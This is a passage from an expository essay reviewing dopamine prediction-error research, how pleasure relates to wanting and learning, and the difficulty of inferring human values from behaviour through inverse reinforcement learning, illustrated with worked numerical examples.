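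*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected this idea to recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

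The formula for δ gives the same three results. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and there is no discounting. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 10. Once the monkey has learned that the light predicts juice, the error at the light is 10, because the light comes without warning. The error at the juice is then 10 − 10 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 10 = −10.

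Between 55 and 80% of the neurons responded in this way, and they responded similarly to juice and to a small piece of apple. Schultz and colleagues treated the signal as a scalar because inputs from many brain regions converge on these neurons, and their output reaches large areas at once. But at least a fifth of the neurons didn't respond this way. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, see this as an early sign of the diversity that researchers found later.

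The recordings couldn't show that the brain learns from the signal. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats using blocking, in which animals normally ignore a new cue if they already expect the reward that follows it. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the new cue. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes a typical design. Rats first learn that two lights predict two kinds of food pellet. The researchers then add a different sound to each light, and while one of the pellets arrives, they activate the rats' dopamine neurons for a second with light delivered to the brain. The rats already expect the pellet, so the stimulation supplies a prediction error that would otherwise be missing. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports a similar effect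 in monkeys. Within about 25 repetitions, adding dopamine stimulation to a juice reward made them prefer the picture that preceded it.

These experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but not what the animals learn. In the standard theory, dopamine raises the value of whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with the events that came next, even when those events had no value, but the cues themselves didn't gain value. Steinberg's rats may therefore have learned that the cue meant food, rather than that the cue was good.

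### Several errors about the same reward

Later recordings revealed much more variety among dopamine neurons. The neurons could be sending different errors about one reward or errors about different things, and only the second would suggest that the brain has several objectives. Similarly, a company can have the single aim of selling more even if its branches report different shortfalls in sales, but if one branch reports on sales and another on accidents, the company may have more than one aim.

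Distributional reinforcement learning is a theory of errors about one reward. According to *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025), it attributes the variety among dopamine neurons to differences in their sensitivity to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue brings 10 drops of juice half the time and nothing the other half. A predictor that learns equally fast from both kinds of surprise settles around the average, 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles around 7.5, because the upward correction there (3 × 2.5) equals the downward one (7.5). One that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles around 2.5.

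If 6 drops now arrive, the three errors are 1, −1.5 and 3.5, because 6 is more than two of the predictions and less than the third. Together, the predictions show how much the amount of juice varies, which the average alone would not show, but all three are predictions about juice.

Neurons could also differ because they receive different information. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* reports that the Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw expected the classic theory to explain his collaborators' recordings from mice in a virtual maze, but it didn't. The mice ran past towers on the left and right, then got water if they turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some dopamine neurons responded to the towers, and others to the mouse's position or movement. When the water came, the neurons responded much more alike.

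In 2024, Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues proposed that each neuron calculates the error from only some features of the situation. For example, when the woman turned a corner and found an open bakery, her estimate rose from 4 to 10, and with γ at 0.9 the error was 5. Suppose the smell of bread contributed 1 to the first estimate and 7 to the second, while the look of the street contributed 3 to both. The error for smell is 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3, and the error for sight is 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, which add up to the total error of 5. Someone recording only from the neuron for smell might think it simply responded to smells, when it was signaling part of the error about bread.

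The model also explains why neurons that respond to towers don't respond to all towers equally. Daw's team reanalysed the recordings and found stronger responses to a tower on the side that was already ahead, which made a reward more likely, than to one on the side that was behind. A neuron that only detected towers would respond equally to both. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* also found visual dopamine signals that fit the model, but cautions that they could come from the superior colliculus instead of the circuits the model describes.

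If all the partial errors mix before they reach the striatum, the brain learns exactly as it would from a single error. If they stay separate, different regions can learn different things. The simulations in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* show that dopamine could in principle deliver several separate errors even though its fibres spread widely.

Liebana's team found evidence that some prediction errors stay separate. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel left or right, depending on which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, using different strategies. Some learned what to do for each side. Others learned the response for only one side, such as the right, and turned the wheel the other way whenever they saw no pattern there. This worked about as well, because a pattern that wasn't on the right was usually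 on the left.

The researchers measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, from the first day of training. In a mouse with the one-sided strategy, dopamine rose only for the pattern the mouse had learned about, even when it chose equally well on both sides. After the other pattern, the water still produced a large dopamine response, as if it were a surprise. The dopamine reflected a prediction error based on only part of what the mouse used to predict its reward.

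When the researchers stimulated this dopamine after wrong choices, five one-sided mice got worse only at responding to the pattern they had learned about. But extra water after wrong choices changed their behaviour in every kind of trial, especially those without that pattern.

To explain this, Liebana and colleagues built a neural network with three losses. Suppose the water is worth 1, and the network predicts 0.5 from the pattern and 0.3 from everything that stays the same between trials. The pathway for patterns learns from an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the pathway for unchanging features learns from an error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An earlier layer, which represents the cortex, learns from the total error, 1 − (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.2. Each part reduces the square of its own error. These losses can conflict, because if both pathways predicted the full reward, the total prediction would be 2, so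 the cortical layer has to balance them.

A brain like this network would have several loss functions in the engineer's sense. But all three concern the same drop of water, so they don't show that the mouse has several objectives.

### Errors about movements

Some dopamine signals seem unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail (the back end) of the striatum. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward prediction errors. In the tail, it rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

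The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned which way they would turn after each sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so it wasn't just a record of movement either. An action prediction error should change in this way. If a mouse turns left when its brain gave that action a probability of 0.5, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it falls to 0.05 once the probability reaches 0.95.

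When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. But they didn't seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation. The signal apparently reinforced the action without making it more attractive.

A simulated learner with only action prediction errors couldn't master the task. It began by choosing left and right at random, and the errors reinforced those random choices. A learner with both signals did better than one with reward errors alone, because once reward had made correct choices more common, the action errors reinforced them. The results in mice fit this account. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but it affected choices more and more consistently once the mice were correct over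 65% of the time.

The action error measures something other than reward, so it gives the brain a separate loss. It supports a separate objective only in a limited sense, since it favours whatever the animal already does, but it can work against reward when circumstances change. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that habits stored in the same part of the striatum can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. For example, a man who has moved house may drive to his old address out of habit, although nothing he wants is there.

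The tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud noises, and other researchers have proposed that dopamine there signals errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that two genetically different groups of neurons may send the two signals, but how these work together is unknown.

### Errors about neutral sounds

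Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, looked for prediction errors about events that had no value. They played rats pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, without food. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the dorsomedial striatum rose at the start of every sound. The responses declined as the 14 rats heard the pairs repeatedly. They fell faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sounds, than for A and C, which came without warning.

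Two more experiments checked that the rats weren't just getting used to the sounds. With five rats, the researchers reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine responses to B and D came back at once. With six others, they kept A and C first but swapped the sounds that followed, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose because the second sound wasn't the one the rats expected, even though they had heard all four sounds many times and B and D still came second.

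When the main group later learned that B meant food, dopamine at the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors. The rats then went to the food port more often during A than during C, although neither sound had ever come with food. They had apparently combined what they knew about A and B with what they had learned about B and food.

A defender of the standard theory could say that new sounds have value because they might prove useful. Costa and colleagues answer that animals don't work to hear sounds they have learned about in this way. Also, if B were valuable, the response to A, which predicts it, should have grown during training, but it declined. This is a good answer to the idea that B itself was rewarding, but a weaker one to the idea that information is valuable only while it is new.

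The study has other weaknesses. The follow-up groups were small, and in the final test dopamine didn't differ between A and C even though the control rats behaved differently. But other findings support the same conclusion. Dopamine neurons also respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are similar in value. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pattern of activity across neurons indicates what the surprise was, which a single number for better or worse couldn't do.

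### A separate signal for nutrients

Sensory and action errors don't indicate whether an outcome is good or bad. Signals from the gut are better candidates for separate objectives because they concern things the body needs. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the reward that keeps animals eating a food arises during digestion, outside awareness, and depends on the body's state. On their account, pleasant tastes come earlier and help an animal learn what to eat, but don't sustain the behaviour on their own.

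Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, traced one such signal in mice. They offered the mice two flavoured drinks and sent sugar straight to the stomach whenever a mouse licked one of them. After six days, mice chose that flavour 81% of the time. When the researchers silenced midbrain dopamine neurons during training, mice chose it only 53% of the time. These mice could still learn to avoid a flavour that came before sickness, so learning about nutrients and toxins depends on different systems.

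The nutrients triggered dopamine release in a small area at the front of the amygdala, but not in the nucleus accumbens. The release started about 48 seconds after the nutrients reached the stomach. When the researchers stimulated dopamine in that part of the amygdala, mice came to prefer a flavour without calories, but they didn't eat more and wouldn't work for the stimulation. Stimulation in the nucleus accumbens encouraged eating and drinking but didn't teach the mice to prefer the flavour.

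Such specialised pathways could help explain why thirsty animals wouldn't peck a key for water delivered to the stomach in the experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss. Grove and colleagues note that animals will learn to lick a flavoured liquid for nutrients delivered to the stomach, but won't learn to press a lever for them. Animals may use signals from the gut to learn about flavours but not about keys or levers.

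But the gut has other routes to the dopamine system. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* describes experiments in which activating the upper gut's nerve cells on the right side of the body, but not the left, raised dopamine in the dorsal striatum and made animals seek more of the stimulation.

Grove's pathway carries a specialised training signal for one kind of good, nutrients, but it may not be a separate objective. Nutrients could be one term in a drive formula like Keramati and Gutkin's, with the amygdala learning which flavours satisfy that drive. It is unclear whether the signal is a prediction error, but there is some evidence that it is, because silencing the neurons reduced eating only when a food had more calories than the mice had learned to expect.

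### Whether one reward can still explain the findings

Supporters of the reward prediction error have extended the theory several times. One extension changes what the animal is assumed to know about its situation. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens often ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. But if the animal's sense of closeness makes its estimates of future reward rise steeply, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, then with γ at 0.9 the errors are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. A prediction error can therefore ramp up too.

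In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) discuss these ramps, along with dopamine's responses to sights and movements and its influence on choice. They accept that the original theory is probably too simple, but defend an extended version of prediction error.

Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, worries that researchers can adjust the reward error theory to fit anything. In his own theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. The Transmitter reports that his theory predicted dopamine release better than the classic one in 11 experiments. For instance, dopamine increased as mice repeatedly received unexpected sugar, whereas the classic theory predicted a decrease. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme replies that other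 versions of the reward error theory can explain most of those results. Namboodiri agrees but says no single version explains them all.

Another defence is that different neurons represent different aspects of one value function. This fits distributional coding and the maze recordings well, and Liebana's partial errors also concern a single reward. It doesn't fit the signal in the tail of the striatum, which didn't depend on the size of the reward or the value the mouse expected.

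One could also limit the theory to the pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, where, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, reward prediction errors are clearest. But this is one of the places where Costa's team found errors about neutral sounds. If those findings hold up, the pathway carries both kinds of error.

These signals can all be called prediction errors, but not errors in predicting a single reward. The neuroscientist Sandeep Robert Datta, who co-wrote the paper with Gershman, told The Transmitter that dopamine seems to signal "errors in general". A brain that learns from errors about rewards, sounds and its own movements has several loss functions.

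An animal whose brain has several loss functions could still have one ultimate goal. Costa's rats learned that sound A led to sound B before either was useful, and later used this knowledge to look for food. Learning which events follow others may be worthwhile because it eventually helps the animal, and habits save effort. The recordings are therefore much better evidence that the brain has several loss functions than that an animal has several ultimate goals.

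### How far the findings apply to people

Most of the evidence for separate dopamine errors comes from mice and rats, because researchers can give them genes that make dopamine visible or let light control particular neurons. Fruit flies and songbirds also have specialised dopamine signals, which suggests that the variety isn't peculiar to rodents. Monkeys are closer to humans, and Greenstreet and colleagues point out that a distinct group of dopamine neurons serves the tail of the monkey's caudate, which corresponds to the tail of the striatum in mice. These neurons fire before the eyes move towards the side opposite them, but differences in reward don't activate them. The researchers who recorded these neurons thought they were responding to what the monkey saw, while Greenstreet and colleagues think they may signal action errors.

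The nutrient signal has the most direct human counterpart. When Grove and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake, they found dopamine release after the drink at the front of the left amygdala, the same area as in mice. The scans can't show whether that release taught them to prefer the flavour.

Recordings as fast as those in animals are rare in people. The three patients in the study by Sands and colleagues played only for money, so the recordings couldn't show errors about neutral events or movements. People probably have several dopamine prediction errors, since they share much of the system with other mammals. It is much less certain whether the errors divide up in the same way, or how they contribute to goals such as a career or a friendship, which researchers can't study with the water rewards they give animals.

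## How felt pleasure relates to reward and prediction error

Dopamine recordings measure signals that train an animal's brain, but not what the animal feels. When the woman turned the corner and found an open bakery, she had a prediction error but no reward yet. The reward came when she ate the bread, by which time there was no prediction error. If pleasure is the reward, she enjoyed only the bread, and if it is the prediction error, she enjoyed only finding the bakery. Pleasure could also be something else, such as a running impression of how things are going that affects learning only indirectly.

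### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he thought so too, until his experiments with rats changed his mind.

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in their striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In Berridge's terms, they had lost "wanting" but kept "liking". Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more signs of liking it.

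*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes studies in which researchers blocked people's dopamine receptors with drugs or lowered their dopamine through diet. People said they enjoyed food, cocaine and heroin as much as before, but they had less desire for more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, also give normal ratings to milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

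Lowering people's desire for a drug in this way didn't make the drug less pleasant, which is evidence against pleasure and reward being a single quantity that also produces desire. But pleasure might still be the reward r in the formula for δ. The brain would calculate the prediction error δ from r, so blocking dopamine could weaken δ and leave r intact.

Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo. Something reinforced these choices without any pleasure the users could report.

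Robinson and Berridge think addiction widens the gap between wanting and liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to things associated with it. These people then want the drug more, even if they don't like it any more than before.

It is less clear that dopamine is responsible for wanting and the brain's opioids for liking. In *Effects of methamphetamine on two measures of reward*, Molla, DeBrosse and colleagues (2025) gave 88 healthy adults methamphetamine, which enhances dopamine function, and it made them euphoric, though the drug also acts on other chemical messengers. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced wanting but not liking, while a dopamine blocker had no robust effect. Wanting and liking may still be distinct, but these results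 make it doubtful that each has its own chemical.

### A formula for momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied how feelings change with rewards and prediction errors. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. The formula that best explained their ratings was

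Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of a chosen gamble, which is the average of its two outcomes, and RPE is the actual outcome minus that average. The sums run over every trial j up to the current trial, t. w₀ is the baseline mood, and the other weights set how much each kind of event affects mood. Here γ discounts the past instead of the future, and it averaged 0.61.

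Suppose a man has a baseline happiness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with w₂ at 4 and w₃ at 8. On his first trial, he chooses a gamble between £2 and nothing. Its expected value is 1, so his happiness while he waits is 50 + 4 = 54. If he wins nothing, the prediction error is −1 and his happiness falls to 50 + 4 − 8 = 46. If the gamble had been between nothing and losing £2, its expected value would have been −1. Getting nothing would then have been a prediction error of +1, and his happiness would have been 50 − 4 + 8 = 54. The same outcome of £0 can therefore leave him either below or above his baseline. A drop of 4 fades to about 2.4 after one more trial and to about 0.3 after five.

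Participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end. A model that included rewards but not expectations explained their ratings less well. The results were similar when the screen always displayed people's earnings, and when 18,420 unpaid volunteers played a version on their phones. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists a preregistered replication that mostly confirmed the findings.

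The scans don't show that the brain's reward signals produce the feeling of happiness. Activity in the ventral striatum during the choices predicted later happiness, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that this activity explained how the choices affected happiness. When people were about to give a rating, their happiness was related to activity in the right anterior insula, not the ventral striatum.

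The results suggest that it matters whether a surprise is good or bad, as in Van de Cruys's account of emotion. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that people tend to feel good when they correctly predict what they will perceive, whereas gamblers feel good when they do better than they predicted.

### Whether mood follows learning

Rutledge's participants knew the odds of each gamble, so their prediction errors couldn't teach them anything useful. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on one of two racing cars and had to learn from experience which was more likely to win. The screen showed how many points a win by each car would earn, and these amounts varied at random.

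Suppose someone thinks a car has a 0.8 chance of winning, and it wins. The error in her estimate of its chances is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Her reward prediction error is 10 − 8 = 2 for a 10-point prize and 50 − 40 = 10 for a 50-point prize. People considered both the chances and the prizes when they bet, but their happiness followed the errors in their estimates of the chances more closely than their reward prediction errors.

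The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. A model based only on wins and losses predicted happiness about as well overall, so people may have just enjoyed winning, whether or not they learned anything from it.

Some evidence also suggests that mood and learning don't always change together. When the better car changed every 20 races, people's learning rate was about three times as high as when the better car stayed the same, but the effect of earlier races on their mood didn't fade any faster. People whose moods reacted more to prediction errors didn't learn faster either, as we might expect them to if happiness were the training signal or a direct report of it.

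How strongly prediction errors affect mood also seems to vary with mental health. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, gave questionnaires and a gambling task to a non-clinical sample of 1,026 people. They separated symptoms specific to depression or anxiety from symptoms common to both. Prediction errors affected mood less in people with more depression-specific symptoms, and more in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms, though both relationships were weak.

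### Whether feelings train choices

In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) studied what determines people's feelings and whether those feelings influence later choices. They use "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is.

Parr and colleagues compared three theories, in which felt pleasure depends on reward, on prediction error, or on comparison with the missed alternative. If a woman wins $2 when she expected $1, and then sees that the other option would have paid $3, her reward is 2, her prediction error is 1, and the comparison is 2 − 3 = −1. A larger win raises all three, so it was often unclear from earlier experiments which of them mattered. Parr and colleagues estimated the separate effects of winnings, expectations and missed alternatives, and then worked out which mixture of the theories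 best explained those effects.

In one experiment, 79 students chose between pairs of pictures that won or lost them money, saw what both pictures paid, and rated how they felt in general. Prediction errors explained about half of the effects, comparisons with the other picture about a quarter, and reward about a fifth. In another experiment, 120 people rated how a particular picture or outcome made them feel, and reward explained about 70%. All three factors mattered in both experiments. The tasks differed in other ways, but Parr and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question caused much of the difference in the factors' relative importance. If so, a formula fitted to happiness ratings depends partly on that wording.

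Another experiment with 323 students tested whether feelings affect learning. On each trial, a box on the screen contained a win or a loss of $2, and the student chose one of two pictures. Half the time, the student got the win or loss in the box regardless of the choice. Otherwise, the chosen picture gave a win of 5 cents, a loss of 5 cents, or nothing. The students didn't know that all the pictures had the same odds.

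Suppose a student gets 5 cents from a picture while the box contains a $2 win. He had a 50% chance of getting the $2, so he expected about $1, and his prediction error is about −$0.95. If the box had contained a $2 loss, the same 5 cents would have been about $1.05 better than he expected. The amount in the box was unrelated to how good the picture was, but students felt worse about a picture's payment when they had missed a win, and they were less likely to choose that picture later. Parr and colleagues conclude that feelings, as well as money, reinforce choices.

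The feeling itself might still have no effect on choices. The students' brains could have compared each payment with the amount in the box, and this comparison could have produced both the feeling and the later choice. Parr and colleagues answer that a judgement that determines how people feel is part of their emotional response. This definition is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. The experiment suggests that something closely tied to feeling trains choices, but this may not be the conscious experience.

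Feelings could also influence learning by changing how people value what happens next. A mood that did this would adjust a training signal rather than act as one. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* describes models in which mood tracks "momentum", or whether things are getting better or worse. Parr and colleagues cite an experiment by Eldar and Niv in which people valued outcomes more highly when they were already in a better mood.

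### A brain pattern for pleasure

If pleasure differs from wanting and learning, the difference might show up in brain scans. *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (Kragel, Treadway and colleagues, 2023) combined scans of 494 people from 28 studies. Ten of the studies used pleasant things, such as music, erotic images and pictures of food. The others involved pain, negative emotions or tasks that demanded mental control. The researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished pleasure from these other states, then tested it on four separate sets of scans.

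The pleasure pattern responded more strongly to a pleasant drink than to a neutral one about 80% of the time (chance is 50%), and more strongly to captioning funny cartoons than to a similar task without humour 82% of the time. It was less accurate with money, at 68% both for cues that promised $5 instead of $1 and for wins compared with losses. A pattern from another study, designed to detect monetary reward, distinguished wins from losses 85% of the time but didn't reliably detect pleasure.

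Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, reduced both the pleasure people reported from erotic images and the pattern's response to them. It had no clear effect on either when people won money.

So the pattern seems to track pleasure at least partly independently of motivation and learning. But it may have responded weakly to money only because small sums bring little pleasure. A better test would use experiences that are equally pleasant but differ in how much people want them or learn from them. The tests were also small, with only 13 people tasting the drinks.

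### Pleasantness as an input to motivation

Byrnes proposes that pleasantness affects motivation but is distinct from it. In his theory, a thought's valence determines whether it is kept or discarded. That valence is a weighted average of a learned guess about how good the thought is and a signal from innate circuits. He identifies the innate signal with pleasure and displeasure.

Suppose a man is cold and thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. If the pleasantness is −2 and the learned guess is 6, weighting them equally gives a valence of 2. He goes upstairs because he wants to, even though he doesn't like it.

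Pleasantness also trains the guess. During a massage, the innate signal has most of the weight, and the guess moves towards it. If the pleasantness is 5 and the guess starts at 1, correcting a fifth of the difference raises the guess to 1.8. After many such corrections, the idea of another massage will be appealing. When the man is working on a maths problem, the innate circuits contribute little, so his brain mainly uses later guesses to correct earlier ones. The same happens in the formula for δ when r is 0.

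In Byrnes's theory, pleasantness is a training signal with a role close to that of the reward r. Because learned predictors feed into the innate circuits, an email from a close friend can be pleasant. Byrnes holds the theory tentatively, and gives a 30% chance that he will consider it importantly wrong within a year or two.

The theory explains well how a person can want something without liking it, but the cocaine users are harder to explain because they reported no pleasure that could have trained the guess. Cocaine might have acted directly on the learning process. If so, a person can learn to want something without finding it pleasant.

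The 2026 conference abstract *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* also separates feeling from motivation. It argues that philosophers have confused felt valence with value, the common currency people use to compare options. Felt valence depends partly on the sense. For example, most brain responses that track how pleasant a taste is differ from those that track how pleasant a sight is. If this is right, Carruthers's single natural kind is two kinds, and people could have a common currency for choice without having one kind of pleasure.

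According to the abstract, people confuse felt valence with value partly because the two involve many of the same brain regions. But we would also expect that overlap if they were the same thing. The two patterns that Kragel and colleagues compared are better evidence for a distinction, since one detected pleasure and the other monetary reward. Their pleasure pattern detected pleasure from both drinks and jokes, so different pleasures may have something in common.

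### Whether pain follows the same division

For pain, the opposite of liking would be unpleasantness, and the counterpart of wanting would be the urge to escape. In *Dopamine Precursor Depletion Influences Pain Affect Rather than Pain Sensation*, Tiemann, Heitmann and colleagues (2014) gave 22 healthy men a drink that lacked the amino acids the body uses to make dopamine and, on another day, a drink that contained them. Each time, they applied painful laser pulses to the men's hands. Lowering dopamine didn't change how strong the pain felt, but made it more unpleasant.

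This differs from the results for food and drugs, where lowering dopamine reduced wanting but left liking unchanged. The evidence is limited, however. *Dopamine and Pain Sensitivity* reports that neither a dopamine blocker nor a similar drink affected thermal pain sensations. That agrees with Tiemann and colleagues' finding on the strength of pain but doesn't confirm their finding on its unpleasantness.

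Tiemann and colleagues also didn't measure how much the men wanted the pulses to stop. Some patients with pain asymbolia neither mind pain nor pull away from it, so unpleasantness and the urge to escape may be more closely linked than liking and wanting. To test this, researchers could lower people's dopamine, have them rate how unpleasant each pulse is, and let them work to avoid the next one. If people found the pain just as unpleasant or more so but worked less to avoid it, unpleasantness and the urge to escape would be separable, much as liking and wanting are.

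## What this means for modelling human values

An app that orders someone's dinner has to infer what she wants from what she has chosen before. Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. It involves looking for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, which reverses the usual reinforcement learning task of finding behaviour that earns a given reward.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had in 2000 for studying how to infer a reward from behaviour. Reinforcement learning might be a good model of how people and animals learn, and a machine that knew the right reward could learn to behave well. They also thought a reward often describes behaviour more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation. Engineers have since inferred rewards from expert demonstrations and used them to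 guide self-driving cars in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Cake when tired, salad when rested

People don't always choose what they like best, so the usual model makes better options more likely but not certain:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the total reward a person expects from action a, and the sum runs over all the actions b she could take. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the best action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks it.

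Suppose someone picks cake over salad 90% of the time. Under a softmax choice rule, β × (Q(cake) − Q(salad)) must then be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. We can infer only this product from their choices, so we can't tell whether they like cake a little better and choose carefully or like it much better and choose carelessly.

Suppose a woman picks cake 90% of the time when she is tired and 10% when she is rested, and she is tired on half of all evenings. Overall, she picks cake 50% of the time. If the app gives each food one fixed reward, its best prediction is 50% every evening, which matches her overall rate but is off by 40 percentage points each time. That prediction might suggest that she doesn't care what she eats, although anyone who knew how tired she was could usually guess her order.

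Adding tiredness to the model solves the prediction problem. With β at 1, cake is worth 2.2 more than salad when she is tired and 2.2 less when she is rested. This is still one reward function, but it depends on her state, as Keramati and Gutkin's formula depends on hunger.

It is still unclear what the app should order for her. Perhaps her values change, and cake is better for her when she is tired. Or perhaps she always values salad more, by 2.2, and tiredness adds a pull of 4.4 towards cake that isn't part of her values. She might also always value cake more, but usually choose salad when rested because she worries about what people will think. All three accounts predict that she chooses salad 90% of the time when rested and 10% when tired. To serve her values, the app should order salad when she is rested and cake when she is tired under the first account, always order salad under the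 second, and always order cake under the third.

### Why more behaviour doesn't help

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem applies to any behaviour. They model a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into choices. Any behaviour fits a perfect planner whose reward is for doing exactly what the person does. It also fits a planner that always picks the worst option, combined with the opposite reward, and a person with no reward at all, whose planner simply produces those actions.

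Watching the person for longer can't rule these explanations out, because they predict the same choices in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, while a true account of a person, with all her biases, is probably more complicated. They conclude that the observer has to assume something about which choices are mistakes, and that this assumption can't come from behaviour alone.

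People constantly make such assumptions about each other. If the woman groans the next morning and says she should have had the salad, her friends will conclude that eating the cake was a mistake. But groaning and talking are behaviour too, and they show that eating the cake was a mistake only if her friends already assume that regret is a better guide to what she values than appetite is.

Beliefs also make it harder to infer values from choices. The woman might choose salad because she wrongly thinks the cake contains nuts. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that methods for inferring rewards generally assume some knowledge of the environment, and that none is designed to infer a person's whole mental state from behaviour alone.

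Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by observing people in more varied conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough, an inferred reward will work in a new environment even though the true reward remains partly unknown. Such proofs assume that the observer knows how the observed experts turn rewards into choices, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's result calls into question.

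### Learning several rewards at once

Several methods published in 2026 no longer try to fit everything with one fixed reward. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained simulated robots using feedback from several teachers who wanted different things. Each teacher watched pairs of short clips and said which was better. The program then learned a separate reward for each teacher with a standard formula:

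P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R is the total reward in a clip. If a teacher's reward is 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B, she should prefer A about 88% of the time.

In one test, one teacher wanted a cheetah-like robot to run fast and another wanted it to move slowly to save energy. Suppose the first prefers a clip of a sprint over a slower one 88% of the time and the second only 12% of the time. If a program pools their answers, the sprint wins half the time, so the program learns that speed doesn't matter. Pooling the choices of the woman who switches between cake and salad would produce the same kind of error.

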